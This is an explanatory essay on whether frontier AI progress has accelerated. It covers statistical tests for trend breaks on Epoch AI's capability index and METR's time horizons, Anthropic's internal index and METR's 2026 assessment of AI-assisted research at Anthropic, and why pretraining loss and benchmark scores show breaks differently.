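A kinked line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it can bend where the data bend. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this by adding a penalty of k · ln(n) to a measure of how badly a curve fits, where k is the number of adjustable quantities and n is the number of data points. A lower total is better. A straight line has two adjustable quantities, and the kinked line has four, including the date of the kink. With 17 data points, each quantity adds about 2.8 to the penalty, so the kink had to reduce the misfit by almost 6 to lower the BIC. It reduced the misfit by about 9, and the BIC fell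 from 50.4 to 47.0.

Epoch AI converts this difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7. Someone who initially thought a kink and a steady trend equally likely should therefore favour the kink by 5.7 to 1, while someone who thought a steady trend four times as likely should favour the kink by about 1.4 to 1. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the 17 records 2,000 times, the kinked line had the lower BIC in about 80% of cases.

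That is moderate evidence, and the method probably overstates it a little. The BIC penalizes the break date as one ordinary parameter, which is too small a penalty when the date is chosen by searching most of the record. The fit also assumes that the models' distances from the line are independent of each other. If new training methods instead arrive at random and raise the level permanently, as in the unit root view of output, a few lucky years could look like a kink. Epoch AI also compared the kink only with a straight line here, so the result is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it did so suddenly.

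### Four metrics and eight curves

A harder test is to fit a curve to the early data and see how well it predicts the later data. A curve with too many parameters tends to fit the noise in the early data and then predict badly. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI ran this test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

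The eight candidate curves included a straight line, a line with an optional kink, a pair of separate lines (one for reasoning models and one for the rest), and a hyperbola. The other four curved upward smoothly, some more strongly than others.

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and measured each curve's errors on later models. It then added the next observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors in the six months after each round's data ended. Afterwards it removed single observations, or blocks of them, to see whether the ranking depended on a few models. Any curve that overtook the winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best.

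Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four metrics. The pair of lines did best across those three, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The acceleration may therefore be limited to the kinds of work companies trained for. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed a break.

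The other three metrics are not independent confirmations. The mathematics index and the ECI share some benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and all three metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in those fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. The forecasting rounds also overlap. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains fewer than four separate half-years, so the same few models decided many of the rounds.

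Several smooth curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, because the candidates differ so little over a short record. For example, the lines that Epoch AI later fitted to the ECI rise from 123 in March 2023 to 162 in June 2026, with a switch to the line for reasoning models in September 2024. The curve 123 + 6t + 1.86t², where t is years since March 2023, starts and ends at the same scores and stays within 4 points of the lines in between. By comparison, the 90% range for a single model's score is often 5 points wide. But the curve keeps getting steeper, so by June 2028 it reaches 205, while the line for reasoning models reaches 190. This 15-point gap is about a year of progress at the new rate, and the data up to 2026 give little basis for choosing between the two forecasts.

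### A leap as well as a kink

Epoch AI repeated its comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models with data from September 2026. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by 14, a slope ratio of about 2.2. The trend for reasoning models was still linear.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. On that date the line for reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the other line, a jump in level equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 it is about 18 points above the old trend, and the faster rate accounts for roughly three-quarters of that lead.

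A jump in level would help explain why the earlier fit, which required the two lines to meet, put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Lines with slopes of 6 and 14 and a gap of 4.7 points in September would meet about seven months earlier, in February. So when a break combines an upward jump in level with a change of slope, a model that allows only the change of slope will tend to date the break too early.

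However, reasoning models cannot explain all of the acceleration. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, the best model almost a year later, scored 126.5. Over the following year, the record for non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, to 137.6. The average of 6 points a year combines a flat year with a fast one, and the fast year began months before o1-preview. If the flat year was the unusual one, the old rate was higher than 6 points a year and the true slope ratio is smaller than 2.2.

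Epoch AI warns that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean. Within a few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, spend more computing power on each answer, and train models to reason at length before answering. Any of these changes could have contributed to the acceleration, and some non-reasoning models may have benefited from the added reinforcement learning.

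### METR's trend, measured twice

METR's original data, from March 2025, showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR noted that progress might have been faster since 2024, but it had data from only about six models to support this. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time with the original tasks | Doubling time with the revised tasks |
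|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised figure for the whole period still uses the old estimates for the earliest models. Since 2024 the horizon has doubled about every three and a half months on the original tasks and about every three months on the revised ones. That is 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast as the long-run average. Epoch AI fitted a kinked line to this metric and found a smaller break, a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

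Much of the difference between the two columns comes from the choice of tasks. METR had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. On the new set, the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Lowering an early point and raising a late one makes the line steeper. METR considers the new set better, but it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and thinks the trend it now measures is slightly different.

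The doubling time can be much more certain than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. METR had treated the human times as exact, so ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger testers. Those tasks would then seem shorter than they should, and the effect would be greatest for the newest models.

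### When models outgrow the tasks

METR needs tasks that are too hard for a model in order to find the model's limit. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The revised set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put its horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. Lee thinks this score contributed a lot to the impression that progress was accelerating again, but warns that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. A comparison with the previous model supports this caution. Claude Opus 4.5, released ten weeks earlier, had a horizon of 5.3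 hours on the revised tasks. Opus 4.6 should then have reached 6.8 hours if horizons had gone back to doubling every seven months, or 9.4 hours if they were doubling every 89 days. Both figures are inside METR's range, so the score for Opus 4.6 could not show which pace was right.

By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours, which *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes as the upper edge of METR's range. METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially,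 but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

So the trend is best established for work that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from the same month, argues that the trend badly misrepresents ordinary research work. It uses figures from inside AI companies, where models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant gap would be a difference in level and would not affect the pace of progress. But OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026, which would mean a slower rate too. Four months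 is a short period, though, and researchers may give AI harder or vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate at any given length.

### A jump in level that took two years?

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, accepts that progress sped up but expects the faster pace to end in 2026 or 2027. The reason is that the expansion of reinforcement learning Toby Ord described took little computing power at first. Once this training takes up a large share of companies' computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total.

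The post calculates the effect of such an expansion over two years. A horizon that doubles every three and a half months would double nearly seven times, compared with about three and a half times at the old pace. The extra doublings would make the horizon roughly ten times as long as it would otherwise have been, a gain of about two years of progress at the old rate. If the old rate then returns, the chart will eventually show two parallel lines two years apart, and the apparent jump in rate will have been a gradual jump in level.

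This path looks the same as a lasting jump in rate while the extra gain is still arriving, so we can only distinguish them with data from after it stops.

Some readers of the post thought progress had already returned to its old rate on a stricter version of METR's measure, the length of tasks on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On that chart, progress seemed to stall after GPT-4, rise steeply as reinforcement learning grew, and return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, at a higher level than before. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the same line. A slow jump in level should produce this pattern. But the 50% horizon, which had previously moved with the 80% horizon, did not clearly slow down. The two may have differed because noise raised the latest 50% estimates, as some METR staff reportedly suspected.

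Later ECI scores are evidence against an early return to the old rate. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the record rose 7.4 points, from 155.1 to 162.5, a rate of about 15 points a year. At the old rate of 6 points a year, it would have risen about 3 points. No model had beaten the June record by mid-August, so the record was then 2 points below the trend for reasoning models, but within the 90% range that Epoch AI gives for the next leading model.

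These scores are evidence against the simplest version of the forecast, in which the gains from reinforcement learning ran out around the end of 2025 and nothing replaced them. They don't refute the forecast itself, which allowed until 2027 for the slowdown to finish. AI's help with research may have replaced those gains. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to such help. If other leading companies had a similar boost, it could have hidden the end of a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, and the single straight line on the ECI chart could have two causes, one after the other. To separate them, analysts would need to know how much computing power companies devoted to reinforcement learning and how much each increase improved their models. Companies rarely publish such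 details, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

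## Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's trend in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend. The first evidence suggested a jump in level from one unusually large model. By November METR had seen scores for newer, unreleased models, and those scores fit a change in rate better than a jump in level. Analysts still disagree about when the rate changed, how much of the change came from AI, and whether Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI.

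### The slope ratio

Anthropic introduced its own index, the AECI, in the Mythos Preview system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The AECI uses the same formula as the ECI but different data. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few benchmarks and models link the public data to the internal data, so a score of 150 on one index may not mean the same as 150 on the other.

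To look for a change of pace, Anthropic kept only the models that had set a new company record. It then fitted a line with two pieces, one for the records before a chosen breakpoint model and one for those after it. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

Mythos Preview's score was uncertain because most of the benchmarks had become too easy to measure its ability precisely. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were large. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. It also did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

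Anthropic uses a high slope ratio as a warning sign that it needs to explain, and rules out an AI-driven speedup if progress has not accelerated. In this case, it concluded that AI had not doubled its pace of progress. It considered its most direct evidence to be interviews with the people behind the gains it could identify, who said the AI models of the time had not helped them much. Anthropic could not publish the details without revealing its research.

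Anthropic also estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one its staff had reported. When Anthropic followed up on several early claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution, it found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

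Anthropic's remaining reason was that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from older models. The effect of Mythos Preview itself could appear only in later models, so no score from April could show whether it was speeding up research.

### A jump from one large model

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, strengthened the case for a jump in level. In the model's system card, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight records up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or 5.1 months of progress. Opus 4.7 came out later but was only about 1 point above it, or less than a month of progress.

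If better methods had sped up progress across all of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. Its position suggests that Mythos Preview was ahead mainly because it was bigger, as Todd had inferred from its price. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Opus. It guesses that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ calculations to train it, which would be close to the industry's long-run trend but could still be well above Anthropic's own.

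Size is an incomplete explanation because Anthropic's earlier models also grew from time to time, and a line fitted through them already includes the average effect of that growth. Only an unusually large increase in size would put a model above the line.

The slope ratio could not settle the matter, because a jump in level also raises it. Suppose the earlier models lie exactly on a trend of b points a year, and only the newest stands above it, by J points. If the breakpoint is w years before the newest model, a line from the breakpoint to that model has a slope ratio of

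1 + J / (b · w)

For Mythos Preview, J/b is 5.1 months. The ratio is about 3.6 if the breakpoint is two months earlier, 2.3 if it is four months earlier, and 1.9 if it is six months earlier. A jump in level with no change of rate can therefore produce most of Anthropic's range. In that case, the ratio should fall towards 1 as newer models arrive, because w grows while J stays the same, whereas it would stay high after a lasting rate jump.

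Opus 4.7 added no evidence to this test, because Anthropic's calculation uses only record scores and Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview. The slope ratio was unchanged and still depended on one model, as Todd had warned.

The size of the lead also depended on the comparison. Todd read Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress in 2.2 months, a lead of just under four months. On a chart by the writer Ramez Naam, Mythos Preview seemed to be on trend. One of Todd's readers pointed out that both charts used the same AECI scores. Naam had converted them to the ECI scale to compare Anthropic with OpenAI and Google. So the model could be a leap for Anthropic while roughly matching the industry trend. The lead was clearer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI combined about fifteen public benchmarks, most of which test how well AI can exploit software weaknesses, and found Mythos Preview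 around seven months ahead of trend.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic kept reporting faster progress in later system cards. It put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment appeared, and at 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute and headcount, and they held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

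| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate equals almost two years at the old rate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the effect on more complex work is uncertain.

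According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, in which case the figure of 1.9 probably exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, so the 1.4 may be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

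METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If so, the yearly gain from everything else grew by a larger factor than the total did. Suppose compute growth used to provide half of the yearly gain and still provides the same number of points. For the total to rise to 1.9 times its old size, the other half must rise to 2.8 times its old size. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

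METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain that share was. Taken literally, the estimate means that without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. AI therefore sped up progress by a factor of about 1.6.

Anthropic's own figures give a similar number. In informal polls, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as with no AI. Anthropic had estimated in April that doubling its rate of progress would take a roughly 40-fold gain in productivity. If each doubling of productivity speeds up progress by the same proportion, a 12-fold gain makes progress 1.6 times as fast.

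This agreement weakly supports METR's guess. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The polls also compared current work with having no AI at all, but researchers already had some AI help in 2024 and 2025, so the effect of AI on the change since then should be smaller than 1.6 based on these polls.

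Interviewees described AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI would soon do more research by itself. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

Outsiders can check little of the reasoning on causes because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's full report of about 100 pages, including estimates of algorithmic progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

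METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What the unreleased models added

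METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

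From public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's scores jumped at Mythos Preview and otherwise rose at their old rate. thezvi had always been sceptical of this argument but considered it valid until the scores of the unreleased models appeared. Those scores matter because they extend the record further past April. If Mythos Preview had been only a jump in level, Anthropic's best score should have risen by about 7 points over the next six months, at the old rate of 13.6 points a year. At the rate of about 29 points a year on METR's chart, it should have risen by about 14.

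The slope ratio supports the same conclusion. A single jump of 5.1 months should produce a ratio of only about 1.4 or 1.5 a year after the breakpoint, depending on how the analyst fits the later line. METR's main estimate is 1.9, and its interval starts at 1.5. METR's main method therefore provides fairly good evidence against a pure jump, but some of its alternative methods give ratios low enough to allow one.

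A jump in level combined with a change in slope fits better than a jump alone. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart with both changes at Mythos Preview, and the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Researchers need time to learn to use a new model and to train the next one, so dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. The ratio was then 1.69.

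The next table shows Anthropic's lead over its old trend, in months of progress, under this mixture, a pure jump, and a pure change of rate. Any jump in April is assumed to equal Mythos Preview's 5.1-month lead.

| Reading | April 2026 | October 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, then the old rate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Jump, then 1.63 times the old rate | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| No jump, 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025 | 5 | 11 | 22 |

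All three readings give the same lead in April, so Mythos Preview's score alone could not distinguish them. By October 2026 the pure jump is well behind the other two. Those two differ by only about two months, or a little over 2 points on the AECI, and a single model's score is too uncertain to tell them apart.

Part of the difference between 1.63 and 1.9 probably comes from how the two fits treat Mythos Preview. A fit without a jump can account for the model's lead only with a steeper later slope. Epoch AI's first fit for the 2024 break had the same problem, because it did not allow for a jump when reasoning models arrived.

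The case for including a jump is that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7, which came after it. This gap is harder to explain because METR did not see training compute grow faster, as one might expect if Mythos Preview was ahead because of an exceptionally large training run. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview could have been on Anthropic's compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. METR may also have meant only that compute did not cause the later change of slope, in which case there could still have been a larger run in April.

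The smaller models then caught up quickly. Without the Mythos models, dprkay's recent trend rose by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. These trends cannot both last long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a likely reason for the fast gains. But Opus 5.5 and Model 3 were already close to the Mythos trend, and dprkay thinks distillation explains only part of that.

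dprkay's own guess is that Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. If so, the rate has risen in stages, and a straight line through the whole year understates the current pace. This reading accounts for the jump at Mythos Preview and for the later models, but it also has more adjustable quantities than METR's, with few models to estimate them from. dprkay acknowledges that the pattern could be noise that happens to match what people already expected.

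### One speed-up per company

The blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's findings with a different objection in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), accepting that Anthropic's rate doubled but disputing the cause. The argument starts from the industry-wide break of 2024, when progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed. OpenAI's models sped up at that time, but Anthropic's did not. OpenAI then led the field for a while, so its trend was almost the same as the industry's.

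Anthropic's trend broke in late 2025. The break is visible in the ordinary ECI, without any internal data, and looks similar to OpenAI's. The trend is roughly straight on both sides of the break, but about twice as steep afterward. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before their breaks, so it was also slightly faster after them, which allowed it to catch up and take the lead.

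Two breaks of this kind at different labs do not make the industry four times as fast. Suppose OpenAI's rate doubles from 7 to 14 points a year in 2024, and Anthropic's doubles from 8 to 16 at the end of 2025. Once Anthropic takes the lead, the best score rises by 16 points a year instead of 14, so Anthropic's doubling speeds up the industry only slightly.

The usual explanation for the first speed-up is that OpenAI began large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI agents, which were still too weak in 2024 to help much with research. nostalgebraist asks why large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later at Anthropic, should not also explain the second speed-up.

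Several of the findings from inside Anthropic fit this explanation. In April, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and it lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 as a reason its estimate could be too high. If Anthropic was late to adopt a method that OpenAI already used, the earlier rate would be an unusually low baseline. METR's ratio is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included, which would also make sense if Anthropic was partly catching up.

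The timing is less convincing, because Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, months before the break. The explanation works only if Anthropic expanded this kind of training long after starting it. METR also saw the company's data on reinforcement learning and computing power before it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Readers cannot check that judgement, but METR had far better evidence than anyone working from public scores.

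Both explanations could also be right, one after the other. But the pace would then be even over the whole year only if the gains from reinforcement learning faded about as fast as AI's help with research grew. dprkay's version, a moderate speed-up followed by a larger one, does not require this coincidence.

Hiring is another possible cause. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities has been growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, one called hiring the biggest factor in faster progress and another called it one of the two biggest. Steady growth in staff would not by itself raise the rate of progress, but faster growth could.

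OpenAI's next models are one way to test whether Anthropic sped up because it adopted reinforcement learning late or because AI helped with its research. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily. By dprkay's reading of a chart from the company, the heaviest users roughly doubled their spending on AI between 10 July and 15 August 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile reached about $7,500 a day. OpenAI's trend should steepen for a second time if this kind of help sped up Anthropic, but stay close to its pace since 2024 if Anthropic was only catching up.

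Anthropic's own trend should also depend on what caused the speed-up. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning already takes up so much of training compute that its share may be impossible to double again. If the expansion of reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, Anthropic's gains should slow when that expansion ends. If AI's help was the main cause, progress should stay fast or speed up as the models improve. A lasting slowdown would count against that explanation, unless growth in computing power or staff had also slowed.

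The most direct test needs Anthropic's unpublished figures on computing power for reinforcement learning, which would show whether that training expanded sharply in late 2025. Anthropic's pretraining loss would also help because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. If that loss also started to fall faster, late adoption of reinforcement learning could not be the whole explanation.

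## How the choice of metric makes breaks appear or vanish

On the ECI, OpenAI's models began to improve faster in 2024. On pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, they barely improved for almost three years, then began improving about seven times as fast in early 2026. Charts can differ like this because an analyst can stretch or compress a scale, which changes the shape of a curve without any new data. They can also differ because the metrics measure different things, in which case no change of scale will make them match.

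### What survives a change of scale

Rescaling a metric means applying the same function, such as a logarithm, to every value. If the function is smooth and always rises with the metric, a jump in level remains a jump, because two different values are still different after rescaling. Under the same conditions, a jump in rate remains a kink, and the ratio of the slopes just before and just after it doesn't change.

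The chain rule of calculus shows why. If z = g(y) is the rescaled metric, then

slope of z = g′(y) · slope of y

where g′(y) is how much the function stretches the scale near y. At a pure rate jump, y is the same just before the break and just after it, so the stretch is the same too, and it cancels when we divide the new slope by the old one.

Averages over longer periods are less robust. Suppose a quantity doubles every year until it reaches 8, and then quadruples every year.

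| | Ordinary scale | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Slope just before and just after the break | 5.5 and 11.1 units a year | 1 and 2 doublings a year |
| Slope ratio at the break | 2 | 2 |
| Slope ratio from one-year averages | 6 | 2 |
| Slope ratio from two-year averages | 20 | 2 |

Even if the quantity had kept doubling, its yearly gain would have risen from 4 units to 8. Fitting two straight lines to it on a linear scale would have shown a kink, even though its percentage growth rate was constant. So whether progress is smoothly accelerating depends on the scale chosen.

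When a break combines both kinds of jump, even the slope ratio at the break depends on the scale, because y also changes at the break. Suppose a metric grows by 1 unit a year until it reaches 10, jumps to 20, and then grows by 2 units a year. On the ordinary scale, its rate doubles. On a logarithmic scale, its growth rate is 10% a year both just before and just after the jump, so only the level has jumped.

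A benchmark can hide progress when scores approach its ceiling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. OpenAI's later models gained much less, reaching 88.7% with GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% with GPT-4.1 a year later. Progress on MMLU therefore seems to stall just before progress on the ECI sped up. But about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating. The 3.8-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4 and that ceiling.

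### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some metrics make steady progress look like a leap. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time.

The next table follows a model whose error rate per step halves every year. It assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never recovers from one.

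| Year | Error rate per step | Success on 50 steps | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.001% | 3 steps |
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 3 | 2.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 4 | 1.25% | 53% | 55 steps |
| 5 | 0.625% | 73% | 111 steps |

Success on the 50-step task stays near zero at first and then climbs by 20 points or more a year, even though the model improves at the same pace throughout. The last column, a simplified version of METR's time horizon, doubles every year, so it has no break on a logarithmic scale.

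In the early 2020s, researchers argued about whether larger language models gained abilities abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. Multi-digit arithmetic was one example. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that most such cases came from metrics that give no partial credit. When they measured how far an arithmetic answer was from the right one, instead of requiring an exact match, the abrupt improvement became gradual.

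Later work found that the metric was only part of the explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, even on metrics that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even when the probability of the right answer improves smoothly, because the scores also depend on how much probability each wrong answer gets.

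Partial credit isn't always the right standard either, because a single false step can invalidate a 50-step proof. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce groundbreaking results. The company says it was not at all clear in advance that such abilities would appear at those losses. The blogger Zvi doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the leap, since nearly everything about the models was improving over the same period. Whatever the cause, the jump is real for a mathematician who needs a finished proof, even if another metric shows smooth progress.

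### OpenAI's loss and its benchmark scores

Developers measure pretraining loss by testing a base model on text it has not seen before. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.99 means the geometric average of p was about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means it was about 47%.

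In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 models on the same sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line in two segments to these losses. In this fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for this ratio is roughly 4 to 10, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

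The ratio is large partly because the old rate was small. Most of the improvement before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, the loss fell by about 0.008, or 0.004 a year. The new pace is about 40 times that, although the ratio could be anywhere from 25 to more than 100 because GPT-4's figure is rounded. When the old rate is close to zero, we can learn little from a slope ratio except that progress has resumed, and the new rate is more useful.

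Zvi notes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over much of the same period, METR's time horizon rose from under four minutes for a late version of GPT-4 to more than three hours for GPT-5. The next table compares the loss of five OpenAI models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Year | Pretraining loss | AECI |
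|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

No rescaling of the loss could produce these scores, because rescaling keeps the models in the same order, and GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The orders differ because developers measure the loss before reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in a reply to Pachocki (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's reasoning models gained most of their ability during reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that the loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

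The 2026 break is just as hard to find in the benchmark scores. OpenAI's AECI rose by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, when the loss hardly moved, and by 27 points in the next 19 months, when the loss fell by 0.141. So the index rose more slowly in the period that contains the sevenfold acceleration. METR also found no comparable speed-up in the ECI, according to 机器之心.

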